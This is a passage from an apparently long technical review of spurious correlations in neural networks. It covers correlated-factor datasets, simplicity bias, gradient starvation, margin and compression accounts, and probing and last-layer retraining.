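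Researchers can also remove some combinations and leave all the others equally common. As Roth and colleagues note, Montero and colleagues did this in 2021 to study recombination, meaning whether networks can handle familiar values in combinations they never saw. For example, removing every sphere in front of five of the ten wall colours takes out 5 of the 40 pairs of shape and wall colour, or 60,000 images, and leaves 420,000. The training set still contains spheres and all ten wall colours, but no spheres appear in front of the five affected colours, while a quarter of the objects in front of the other five are spheres. The overall correlation is fairly weak, but drawing more images from this training set will never supply the missing combinations.

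Roth and colleagues describe this difference using the support of a distribution, which is the set of combinations with a probability above zero. The support is factorised if every value of each factor can occur with every combination of values of the others. Gaussian weights leave the support factorised however strong the correlation is, but keeping only the diagonal or removing combinations does not. In practice, the distinction can disappear. At σ = 0.1, which Roth and colleagues use in many of their experiments, two opposite extremes have a probability above zero of being paired, but no feasible training run would include that pairing.

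### Correlating more than two factors

In collected photographs, many properties are usually correlated with one another. Roth and colleagues therefore extended the Gaussian method to several pairs of factors and to a shared confounder, a single factor correlated with all the others. These are some of their settings for 3D Shapes.

| Setting | Factors that go together |
|---|---|
| One pair | Floor colour and wall colour |
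| Two pairs | Size and shape; floor colour and wall colour |
| Three pairs | Size and orientation; shape and wall colour; object colour and floor colour |
| Shared confounder | Shape and each of the other five factors |

When several pairs of factors are correlated, their weights are multiplied, so an image that is unusual in several respects becomes extremely rare. If each of three pairs has a relative weight of 4.4%, the image has a relative weight of less than 0.01%. Replacing the second rescaled value *z* with 1 − *z* reverses a correlation, so that high values of one factor go with low values of the other. Three separate pairs need six factors, so this setting can't be used with dSprites, where only five factors vary.

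The shared confounder correlates all 15 pairs of the six factors, which is more than the table shows. Only five of these pairs include shape. The other ten are correlated indirectly, as when wall colour and size both go with shape and therefore with each other. Träuble and colleagues give a real example: people's foot length and height are correlated partly because age and sex affect both.

This makes a drop in test accuracy harder to interpret. If a network learns to recognise shapes in such a training set and then fails on the complete set, where nothing is correlated, it may have relied on the wall, the floor, the object's colour, its size, its orientation or some mixture of these. The overall accuracy is the same in each case.

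### Changing one factor at a time

Because 3D Shapes contains every combination of factors, each image has 51 neighbours that differ from it in a single factor: nine for each of the three colour factors, seven for size, three for shape and 14 for orientation. A researcher can show a trained network the same sphere in front of a red wall and then a blue one, with the other five factors fixed. If the predicted shape changes, the wall colour caused the change. The share of images on which this happens directly measures how much the network relies on wall colour.

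Low accuracy on conflicting images can mean either that a network relies on the cue or that it recognises the core feature poorly. To distinguish the two, one can change only the wall colour and check whether the network's answer changes. A network that ignores the wall will give the same answer, right or wrong, in front of any wall, even if it is bad at recognising shapes.

However, the effect of a factor can depend on the values of the others. In one task built from 3D Shapes in *DECAF* (You, 2026), the network must decide whether exactly one of two conditions holds, one about the object's colour and the other about its shape. Changing the colour always changes the correct answer, but whether it changes from yes to no or from no to yes depends on the shape. If we averaged the signed changes in the network's output over all shapes, they could cancel out, and colour would seem to have no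 effect even though it matters for every image.

You uses these controlled changes to test DECAF, a method for explaining predictions. Many such methods alter part of an image and measure how much the network's output changes, but the size of the change doesn't show what kind of change it is. DECAF takes two images that differ in one factor, hides both with the same noise, and gradually reveals them. At each stage it records the difference between the network's outputs for the two images. Differences in the same direction as the final one count as evidence, and those in the opposite direction count as contradiction. If there is almost no final difference, any differences along the way count as fragility.

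Checking such a method requires networks whose reliance on a cue is known from some other measurement. You trained networks to classify shapes while the wall colour agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the images, and saved copies of them at different points in training. The independent measurement was each copy's accuracy on a test set with 95% aligned images minus its accuracy on one with 5%. If *a* and *c* are the accuracies on aligned and conflicting images, this difference is

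(0.95*a* + 0.05*c*) − (0.05*a* + 0.95*c*) = 0.9(*a* − *c*).

This measure is 90 percentage points for a network that uses only the wall and zero for one that uses only the shape. Across 52 saved copies, it correlated at 0.936 with DECAF's evidence for the wall minus DECAF's evidence for the shape.

Another experiment tested whether the method can detect an effect that reverses. In front of one group of walls, the object's colour determined the label in all the tasks. In front of the other group, the colour determined the label in the same way in one task, had no effect in another and had the opposite effect in a third. Across 30 networks, the contradiction score had a correlation of 0.961 with how often the networks' answers swapped. The size of the reaction had a correlation of only −0.036, as we would expect, because a reversed effect can be just as large as a preserved one.

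These conditions favour an explanation method because it receives pairs of images that differ only in the factor of interest. For photographs, someone has to construct the pairs. You's test on real images keeps the foreground object and replaces the whole background, which changes colour, texture and scenery together.

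## Why do networks prefer the easier cue?

A network may follow a spurious feature because that feature predicts the training labels better than the core feature does, as colour does in the 2019 version of coloured MNIST. But networks also follow cues that predict the labels no better, or even worse, if those cues are easier to learn. Researchers call this simplicity bias. To demonstrate it, they need training data in which the easier feature predicts the labels no better than the harder one.

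### Digits joined to photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made such data by stacking an MNIST digit and a small photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of object pictures. One class always pairs a zero with a car, and the other always pairs a one with a truck. Either half of the image is enough to tell the classes apart.

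The researchers trained four kinds of convolutional network on 50,000 images, each pairing a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and all four reached 100% accuracy. They then tested which half the networks used by swapping in the same half of a randomly chosen image. Swapping the digits reduced performance to chance, while swapping the photographs had no effect on performance and left the networks' confidence essentially unchanged. The networks ignored the photographs even though a network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right.

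That figure means the digits were a slightly more accurate cue as well as a simpler one, so the networks may have preferred them partly for their accuracy. A second experiment rules this out by using lists of 50 numbers instead of images, where every number predicts the class perfectly. The first number is above 0.1 in one class and below −0.1 in the other, so a single threshold separates them. Each of the other 49 numbers has five ranges that alternate between the classes, so separating them takes four thresholds. The trained networks used only the first number, even when there were 249 of the complicated features. Without the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complicated ones and reached 100% accuracy.

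Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less accurate. In a tenth of the examples, the first number fell between −0.1 and 0.1 and did not indicate the class, so the best rule based on it was right 95% of the time. The other features, now with seven stretches each, still predicted the class perfectly. The networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, and about 50% when the first number was randomised. They scored at least 98.4% on the training examples, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions. Simplicity bias therefore caused errors even on new data with the same correlations as the training data.

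Networks sometimes rely less heavily on the easier cue. On BiasedMNIST, where a few training images conflict with the colour cue, an ordinary network classified most conflicting test images correctly. Simplicity is also relative, since a digit is harder to learn than a background colour but easier than a photographed object. Counting how often the answer changes gives an exact measure of simplicity for lists of numbers, but it gives no way to compare a digit with a truck. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that this line of work had no general definition of a feature, and they supply a rigorous one for networks with a single hidden layer.

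### Colour, scale, shape and orientation

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared four cues directly. They added colour to dSprites by rendering each shape in white, red, green and blue, then kept only the images in which colour, scale, shape and orientation all indicated the same class, so that each cue alone predicted the three classes perfectly.

The networks were tested on all combinations of colour, scale, shape and orientation. Their answers were scored four times, each time with a different one of these cues as the correct label. A network that follows only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each other cue, because each of those cues agrees with colour by chance in a third of the images.

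The researchers trained three networks: a plain network, a convolutional network (ResNet-20) and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. They repeated each experiment ten times. All three networks scored close to 100% for colour. The plain network and the transformer scored 33.3% for each of the other cues. ResNet-20 made some use of the other cues, most of all scale, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers left colour out of the set of predictive cues, networks relied on scale instead. The order of preference was therefore colour, scale, shape, orientation.

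One explanation is based on the fact that many parameter settings perfectly fit the diagonal training set, in which each colour always appears with the same shape. Some of these settings give a network that follows colour and others give one that follows shape, but no setting can do both, because the two rules disagree on examples that break this pairing. If the colour settings fill a much larger volume of parameter space, training is more likely to end among them.

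To estimate these volumes, Scimeca and colleagues first trained a network to follow a chosen cue, using all combinations of cue values labelled by that cue. They then shifted its parameters by a random amount and trained it for 50 more passes on the diagonal set. Networks that started out following colour still did so after large shifts, while the others increasingly switched to colour as the shift grew. By this measure the order was colour, shape, scale, orientation, with scale and shape swapped from the earlier order. They also joined a colour network to an orientation network by a path of parameter settings that all fit the training set. Networks along most of the path followed colour, switching to orientation only near the orientation end.

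Why should colour have the larger volume? Earlier theoretical work gives a bound on the probability that randomly chosen parameters produce a particular function *f*:

*p*(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest program that computes *f*, and *a* and *b* are constants. Complicated functions are thus exponentially rarer. Nobody can compute *K* in general, so Scimeca and colleagues measured how many parameters a ResNet-20 needed to learn each cue with less than 1% training error.

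| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

This matches the order of preference, but four cues provide only modest evidence. The bound describes random parameters rather than trained ones, and the distance at which a network changes its rule only roughly indicates volume. As in DiagViB-6, the order may also depend on which values the researchers chose for each cue.

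### Gradient starvation

Another explanation is that frequent features can slow the learning of rarer ones during training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a general account of why networks fail to learn some predictive features.

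The preference for the easier cue depends on the shape of the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−*m*)), where the margin *m* measures how strongly the network favours the correct label and is negative when it favours the wrong one. The gradient of this loss with respect to *m* has magnitude 1/(1 + e^*m*), which scales how much the example changes the network's weights.

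1. At the start of training, margins are near 0, so every example pushes with a strength of 0.5 towards all the features that would help to classify it.
2. The easy feature grows fastest and raises the margin of the aligned examples to, say, 5.
3. Their push falls to 0.0067, about a seventy-fifth of what it was. The same factor multiplies the gradient for every feature in the image, including the ones the network has barely begun to learn.
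4. The harder feature then grows very slowly, although it would still be useful on other data.

If the cue gives conflicting examples a margin of −5, their push rises to 0.993, compared with 0.0067 for aligned examples. If they make up 1% of the data, they contribute 0.01 × 0.993 ≈ 0.0099 to the average push, while the aligned examples contribute 0.99 × 0.0067 ≈ 0.0066. The conflicting examples therefore supply 60% of the remaining signal for the core feature. This may be why networks learn much about the digits on BiasedMNIST but ignore the photographs in Shah and colleagues' pairs, which include no conflicting examples. However, a network can also lower its loss on the few conflicting images by memorising them.

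Pezeshki and colleagues make the claim precise for very wide networks, whose output is approximately a linear function of their parameters. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the strengths of two features and *z*₂ is the trained network's response to the weaker one, starvation means that

d*z*₂/d(*s*₁²) < 0.

They prove that when two features overlap slightly across the training examples and *s*₁ > *s*₂, strengthening the first feature reduces what the network finally learns about the second.

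In one experiment, researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to classify points in a plane. When no straight line separated the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the points slightly, so that a line just fitted between the classes, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

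If large margins starve the harder feature, keeping margins small should help the network learn it. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. On the 2019 coloured MNIST, the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. This is weak evidence for starvation, because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does in that task, and the researchers chose the training settings using the test environment.

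A test on celebrity photographs is more relevant, since the label is hair colour and the hair is visible. Gender is the spurious cue, and blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. A variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The variant has four settings, so some of the gain may come from tuning them.

### Geometry and frequency

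The accounts so far assume that the spurious feature is simpler than the core feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that it need not be simpler for a model to rely on it. Ordinary training can produce a model that uses the spurious feature even when the core feature predicts every label and needs only a linear classifier.

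Nagarajan and colleagues start with a case in which a classifier should not rely on the background. In the earlier model of cows and camels, animal and background are each coded as +1 or −1, so the four kinds of image form the corners of a square. The classifier with the largest margin, meaning the widest gap between its boundary and the nearest training point, separates cows from camels by the animal alone. This holds however rare cows on sand are, as long as each corner has at least one example. Correlation alone therefore doesn't explain why such a classifier would use the background. Nagarajan and colleagues identify two other properties of training sets that do, which they call geometric and statistical skews.

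The geometric skew arises because some images of cows are harder to classify than others. As a training set grows, a linear classifier needs larger weights on the core features to fit every image with a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this on MNIST and suspect that larger sets contain more hard cases. The large aligned group therefore needs larger weights than the small conflicting group. A classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the cue for the aligned group and just enough of the core features to get the conflicting group right. The largest-margin classifier has the smallest weights that fit every image with this margin, so it uses the cue.

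Let *r* be the size of the core weights needed for the conflicting images alone, divided by the size needed for all images. If the cue takes the values +1 and −1, its weight *w* satisfies

1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w* ≤ 1/*r* − 1.

With *r* = 0.04, *w* is at least 0.6, so reversing the cue lowers an aligned image's margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an image whose margin was 1. With *r* = 0.9, *w* is at most 0.11, so the same reversal lowers the margin by at most 0.22. For values of *r* between these, the bounds can be too loose to be useful. At *r* = 0.25, for example, they allow any *w* from 0 to 3.

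The statistical skew comes from how often each kind of image occurs, and it affects gradient descent even when the data are just the four corners of the square. At the start, every example contributes equally to the update, so the core weight grows in proportion to 1 and the cue's weight in proportion to *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of aligned examples. At 95% aligned, the cue's weight grows 0.9 times as fast as the core weight. Later training reduces the cue's relative influence, but by then the gradients are small.

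We can calculate how slowly the cue's relative weight falls using the loss e^(−*m*), which behaves much like cross-entropy once margins are large. The cue's weight levels off at ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), or 1.47 when *p* = 0.95, while the core weight keeps growing roughly as the logarithm of training time. The cue's weight is a fifth of the core weight after about 3,600 units of time, and a tenth after about 5.7 million. At a fifth, the classifier already gets all four corners right, but it would fail if the cue became more than five times as strong as in training, or the core feature less than a fifth as strong.

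To isolate the effect of frequency, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with an aligned cue and one with a conflicting cue. They repeated the aligned copies until these outnumbered the conflicting ones by ten to one. Repetition adds no new points, so the geometry of the data stayed the same. Networks trained on the repeated data were still more vulnerable to changes in the cue, both on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured line added. Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that, in the linear case, classifiers do not rely on the cue when the geometric and frequency skews are both absent.

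### A threshold for early training

The factor 2*p* − 1 returns in a simple model by Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They write α for the share of aligned examples, and β_s and β_c for the strengths of the spurious and core features. Strength here means how much learning the feature from one example changes the output on another. The network learns the cue faster at the start of training if

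β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

The multiplier is 2α − 1 because conflicting examples cancel part of the aligned examples' support for the cue, whereas every example supports the core feature. For β_s = 1.5 and β_c = 1, the table shows a case on each side of the threshold.

| | 95% aligned | 75% aligned |
|---|---|---|
| β_s(2α − 1) | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| β_c | 1 | 1 |
| Learned faster at first | Spurious feature | Core feature |
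| Initial growth of the margin, aligned examples | 1.175 | 0.875 |
| Initial growth of the margin, conflicting examples | −0.175 | 0.125 |

When 95% of the training examples are aligned, the network at first gets worse on the conflicting ones. At 75%, it improves on both groups, though more slowly on the conflicting one. For these strengths of the cue and the core feature, the threshold between the two behaviours is α = 83.3%. If the cue is no stronger than the core feature, the share of aligned examples never exceeds the threshold, even at 100%.

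The model assumes a very wide network in which separate parts process the two features, and it describes only the start of training. A network below the threshold still learns something about the cue, and a network above the threshold may learn the core feature later.

Fazla and Hashemi checked the condition with a linear model whose two inputs are the label multiplied by β_c and the cue multiplied by β_s. They report that the loss on conflicting examples changes as the condition predicts. But scaling an input affects both the gradient of its weight and its contribution to the output, so the formula should use the squares of these multipliers as the strengths. In the 75% case, squaring gives 2.25 × 0.5 = 1.125, which is above 1 and reverses the prediction. The check is therefore better evidence for the trade-off between strength and frequency than for the exact threshold.

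### Choosing the shortest description

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put ease of learning and accuracy into one formula. They compare training to compressing the labels of *N* images. A sender could describe a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever information is needed to correct its predictions. The total length in bits is

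*L*(rule) + *N* × *c*(rule),

where *L* is the length of the rule's description and *c* is the average number of bits still needed per label. On this account, a network learns the rule with the smallest total. A simple rule wins on small data sets because *L* dominates. A more accurate but complicated rule wins once there are enough labels for its lower *c* to pay for its longer description.

To test this, the researchers added a third feature to the coloured digits, a watermark in the last column of pixels. As before, the network has to tell low digits from high ones. Each image belongs to one of two environments, and red means "high" in one and "low" in the other. The watermark shows which environment the image comes from, so a network that has memorised the watermarks can work out the label from the colour. The researchers used two settings. The table's last column is calculated for ideal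 rules.

| Setting | Rule | Accuracy in training | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark, 75% of images from one environment | Colour | 75% | 0.81 |
| | Digit | 100% | 0 |
| 50 watermarks per environment, equal environments, 15% of labels flipped | Digit | 85% | 0.61 |
| | Watermark and colour | 100% | 0 |

Without a watermark, more data favours the digit rule. If that rule took 1,000 bits more to describe than the colour rule, for example, its total description would be shorter with more than about 1,230 images. The trained networks relied on colour when they had few images and on the digit when they had many.

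With the watermark, adding training images eventually hurts performance in a new environment with different watermarks. At intermediate training-set sizes, networks relied on the digit because its rule is simpler than memorising 100 watermark patterns, which they had too little data to learn. With more images, they switched to the watermark, which is more accurate in training but useless in the new environment.

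Across many variants, the size at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted size. Networks switched later when there were more watermarks and earlier when the colour cue was less reliable. The switch was gradual, whereas the theory predicts a sudden one.

The prediction is not fully independent of the networks, because Marty and colleagues estimate the length of a rule by training networks on growing data sets in which only one feature is informative, and adding up the extra loss until the networks have learned the rule. A "short" rule is one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The theory still has to predict what happens when the features compete, but it doesn't explain why colour is quicker to learn than shape. All the networks were small and plain, with two hidden layers.

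### Where the accounts make different predictions

Some of these accounts can be true at the same time, and Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains every failure. But the accounts predict different results when researchers change the data or the training.

The compression account and the toy threshold make different predictions about adding more images while keeping the same share aligned. Fazla and Hashemi's condition doesn't depend on the number of images, so the network should continue to favour the cue. The compression account predicts that the network will eventually switch to the core feature if that feature is more accurate. Shah and colleagues' 95% cue would be a good test. It leaves 0.1 bits per label unexplained, so the network should prefer a perfect rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe once there are more than 10,000 examples. If networks still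 didn't use the perfect features far beyond the predicted dataset size, the account would be wrong for that task.

Shah and colleagues found that when every feature predicted the label perfectly, networks used only the simplest one. The largest-margin argument suggests that a network should instead combine the features, because this widens the gap between the classes. Gradient starvation and the compression account fit this result better. In the compression account, a more complicated rule takes longer to describe without saving any bits on the labels, however many images there are.

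Longer training should slowly reduce the cue's relative influence if statistical skew is the only cause. It should not remove the effect of a geometric skew, because the largest-margin classifier uses the cue. Longer training also didn't help in Pezeshki and colleagues' example with points in a plane.

The volume explanation could be tested without gradient descent, by drawing parameter settings at random and keeping those that fit a small diagonal training set. If colour rules fill most of the space, most of the settings kept should follow colour. Gradient starvation gives no reason to expect this result, because the test uses no gradients.

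## Does a network that follows the colour still represent the digit?

As in the example of cows and camels, a network may misclassify a red 2 because its representation doesn't contain the digit's shape or because its last layer doesn't use it. Retraining the last layer helps only in the second case. Researchers have found examples of both cases using probes, retraining and direct changes to trained networks.

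### Probing for a suppressed feature

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify one of these properties, then froze the networks and fitted linear probes for all three. The properties were uncorrelated in the images used for probing, so a shape probe could not score well by using colour.

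They also probed the networks before training. A probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, shape less accurately, and texture least accurately. A high probe score therefore shows that a network learned a feature only if the score was lower before training.

When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour remained almost perfectly readable after training, but shape was much less readable. In two of the three AlexNet layers probed, and in the final representation of ResNet-50, shape was harder to read than before training, so training had partly suppressed it even though it predicted every label. When shape and texture were the two predictive features, the networks favoured shape.

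In another series, one property predicted the label perfectly and a second matched the label in 10% (chance) to 90% of the images. Training always made the perfectly predictive property easier to read, unless its readability was already at the maximum. BiasedMNIST has the same setup, since the digit always matches the label and the colour only usually does.

The result was different when neither feature was fully reliable. For this test, Hermann and Lampinen used lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. Half of each list contained an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract. The other half contained a hard one, which depends on whether exactly one of two particular entries is 1. The hard feature agreed with the label in 90% of the examples, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did.

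A small plain network already relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one when the easy feature was right 80% of the time. This was a poor choice even on the training distribution. The two features err independently, so they disagree on 26% of examples, and the hard feature is right in 69% of those. However, the training set had only 256 examples, and the compression account in the previous section predicts a preference for the simpler rule on a set that small. More data might have changed the outcome.

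Probes could read the hard feature reliably only from networks that used it. Adding a hidden layer to the probe helped little, so the feature was not simply stored in a nonlinear form. Probes could still read single entries from either half of the list with about 80% accuracy, so the networks had kept some of the information needed to compute the hard feature, even though they did not compute the feature itself.

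### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks usually learn the core feature in ordinary training and that the problem lies in the last layer. Their fix, deep feature reweighting, has five steps.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the full training set, including its spurious correlation.
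2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Take images that were not in the training set and balance them, by keeping all those with the rarest combination of label and cue and drawing an equal number from every other combination.
4. Compute the frozen network's representation of each of these images, and fit a new last layer to predict the label. The fit penalises the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero.
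5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

Suppose a network represents animal and background separately as (*s*, *b*), as in the earlier example, and its last layer computes 0.5*s* + *b*. A cow on sand has *s* = 1 and *b* = −1, so the output is −0.5 and the network classifies the image as a camel. In the balanced images, *b* is uncorrelated with the animal, so the new last layer relies on *s* and classifies all four kinds of image correctly, although the representation has not changed.

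Step 3 uses new images because retraining on the original ones works less well. This is probably because the network has memorised some conflicting training images, so features that identify only those images appear useful.

The table shows results on two photograph datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, which a later section examines. Waterbirds has birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair. Group DRO, in the last row, trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups the network does worst on.

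| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| New last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

Retraining the last layer is about as effective as group DRO, but it needs labels for the cue only on the held-out images, while group DRO needs them on every training image. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite a follow-up study by Izmailov and colleagues (2022), who used the same procedure to compare representations. They found that ordinary training produced representations highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as group DRO across several tasks.

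### How much did the biased training teach?

The networks in the table had already been trained on ImageNet, so they probably had useful features for recognising birds before they saw Waterbirds. This makes one of the paper's results harder to interpret. When every bird in the training set had its usual background, the network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on the same birds against plain grey, almost as high as the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network clearly retained information about birds, but it may have learned much of it from ImageNet.

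Without pretraining, a new last layer seems to help less. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) trained a network on Waterbirds from random weights. A new last layer raised its accuracy on conflicting images from 67.4% to 73.3%, a much smaller gain than in the table. The two studies used different networks and slightly different measures, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference.

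Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from random weights on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half, the cue, showed a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half determined the label and showed, depending on the version, a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The cue agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images.

At 95% and 99% correlation, probes classified the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained only on bottom halves, in all three versions. At 100%, the networks followed the cue completely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, but probes could still recover a good deal of information about the bottom half in two of the three versions.

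To check whether the biased training was responsible, they trained other networks on only the top halves, then fitted a last layer to balanced joined images. These networks had learned only to distinguish 0 from 1, yet their features gave the following accuracies on the bottom halves.

| Bottom half | Network trained on top halves only | Network trained on joined images with 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|
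| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | Similar |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | Similar |

Training on joined images clearly improved probe accuracy only for the 7s and 9s. Features that distinguish 0 from 1 also help distinguish coats from dresses, so a probe accuracy of about 92% on the clothes does not show that the network learned anything about them. For cars and trucks, the probe did little better than guessing. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that networks learn the core feature when 1% of images conflict with the cue, but much weaker evidence that they do so when none conflict.

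They also tested a version of coloured MNIST with five colours and five classes of two digits each. Unlike the 2019 task, it has no deliberate label errors. In this version, a network that follows the colour can still represent the digit well. Probes could predict the digit class with nearly the best possible accuracy, even from networks with a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

### When the core feature and the cue are mixed

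A new last layer can only combine the numbers it receives. Chew and Wang tested how much this limits the repair by measuring how strongly a network's predictions respond to the core feature compared with the cue. Each of their images joins a CIFAR-10 photograph, which determines the label, to a digit, which serves as the cue.

For each image, they replace the photograph with one from another image and add up the absolute changes in the network's outputs. They then restore the photograph and do the same with the digit. If *E*_core and *E*_cue are the two totals, the score is the average over images of

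*E*_core / (*E*_core + *E*_cue).

For example, if changing the photograph shifts the outputs by 7 and changing the digit shifts them by 3, the score is 70%. A network that responds only to the photograph scores 100%, even if it often misclassifies the photograph, because the score measures influence rather than accuracy.

| Network | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained without the spurious correlation | 95.6% |
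| Trained with the correlation | 69.9% |
| The same, with a new last layer | 81.6% |
| The same, with a new last layer and an extra layer before it | 83.0% |
| The same, with a new last layer and a retrained last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| The same, with a new last layer and learned weights for image locations | 95.2% |

Retraining the last layer removed less than half the difference between the biased network and the one trained without the correlation. Chew and Wang attribute the rest mainly to global average pooling. The last convolutional layer produces 512 feature maps, each a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly one filter responds at different places in the image. Pooling replaces each map with its average, so the last layer receives only 512 numbers.

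Many whole feature maps scored near 50% on the same measure, meaning that they responded about equally to the photograph and the digit. Individual locations within a map often scored near 0% or 100%. The same filters responded to both halves of the image, but at different locations, and averaging combined the responses.

The best result in the table comes from replacing the plain average with a weighted one. An added attention module, trained together with the new last layer on balanced data, calculates the weights separately for each image and can give the photograph's locations more weight. Since the convolutional layers stay frozen, the rise from 81.6% to 95.2% shows that much of the separation was still available before pooling.

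A linear layer can still separate the core feature from the cue when individual features mix them. For example, adding the two numbers in (*s* + *b*, *s* − *b*) recovers the animal. Separation becomes difficult if all the averages mix the two in similar proportions, or if the balanced set is too small to find the right combination. Scores near 50% for individual features therefore don't explain the failure on their own, and the successful change to the pooling is better evidence.

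Accuracy improved less than the score. On conflicting joined images, it rose from 67.5% with ordinary training to 75.6% with a new last layer and 79.0% with learned location weights as well. So a network can respond almost entirely to the photograph and still classify it fairly poorly.

Location weights also gave no advantage over ordinary last-layer retraining on coloured MNIST. Colour and digit occupy the same pixels there, so only differences between the filters can separate them.

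Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit in a network trained on ImageNet. On images whose shape and texture indicate different objects, the network followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%. A network trained on such images from the start reached 81.4%.

### Removing units and directions

If a biased network computes the core feature partly in separate units, deleting other units should reduce its reliance on the cue. De Moura Matos and colleagues developed BISE, which searches for a subnetwork that relies less on the cue. It gives each neuron or filter an on-off switch and trains the switches without changing the original weights.

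The search uses the biased training set but gives every combination of label and cue the same total weight. With ten classes and 99% aligned images, each conflicting image has a weight of 90 and each aligned one about 0.1. The method also penalises subnetworks if an auxiliary classifier can predict the cue from their remaining units. The search therefore needs labels for the cue, but not a balanced data set.

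They report that the resulting subnetworks are competitive with other methods of reducing bias, and can surpass them after further training. This suggests that biased networks contain usable core features. But choosing which of hundreds of units to keep is a form of training, so the chosen units may not have worked together in the original network. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much the choice of units can achieve by itself.

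Vitry and colleagues looked for directions in the representation instead of individual units, by splitting the activations of trained networks into a small number of non-negative components. In networks trained on coloured MNIST with a spurious correlation, one component matched the direction for colour. Networks trained without the correlation had no such component. On photographs, they ranked the components by how likely each was to represent a cue, then suppressed the highest-ranked ones without changing the weights. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA.

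### Readable does not mean used

These interventions provide evidence that probes cannot, because a probe shows only that a new classifier can read the information, not that the network's own last layer uses it. For example, in the network trained with a perfect correlation, a probe could read the 7s and 9s with 99% accuracy, but the network itself got every image in its worst group wrong.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) tested whether the geometry of the probes is more informative. Singh fine-tuned two small language models to classify sentiment. In one version, negative texts were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, a prefix naming "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" indicated the sentiment. Singh fitted one probe for sentiment and one for the shortcut, then measured the overlap of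 their weight vectors as the absolute cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 when the vectors are perpendicular and 1 when they are parallel.

In Llama 3.2 1B, with the shortcut in 99% of training texts, the overlap was 0.28 for capitals and 0.007 for the speaker prefix. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when its direction aligns with the concept's, and little harm when it is readable but separate. But in runs with fewer training examples, Llama's accuracy was 30 percentage points lower on texts without the prefix than on texts with it. The gap for capitals was 51 points.

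Near-zero overlap therefore does not guarantee safety, because a last layer can still give a separate shortcut too much weight. The results also come from a single random seed. The study reports that penalising overlap improved accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in each of four comparisons. That would be a surprising coincidence, so replication is important.

### Failed probes and probes that do not transfer

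A low probe score doesn't prove that the feature is absent either. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear probes are biased towards directions in which the representation varies a lot. Fitting usually includes a penalty on squared weights. In a direction with a standard deviation of 5, a weight of 0.2 changes the output by 1 for a typical example, with a penalty of 0.04. In a direction with a standard deviation of 1, the same change requires a weight of 1, and the penalty is 25 times as large. If the cue varies more than the core feature, the probe will tend to use the cue.

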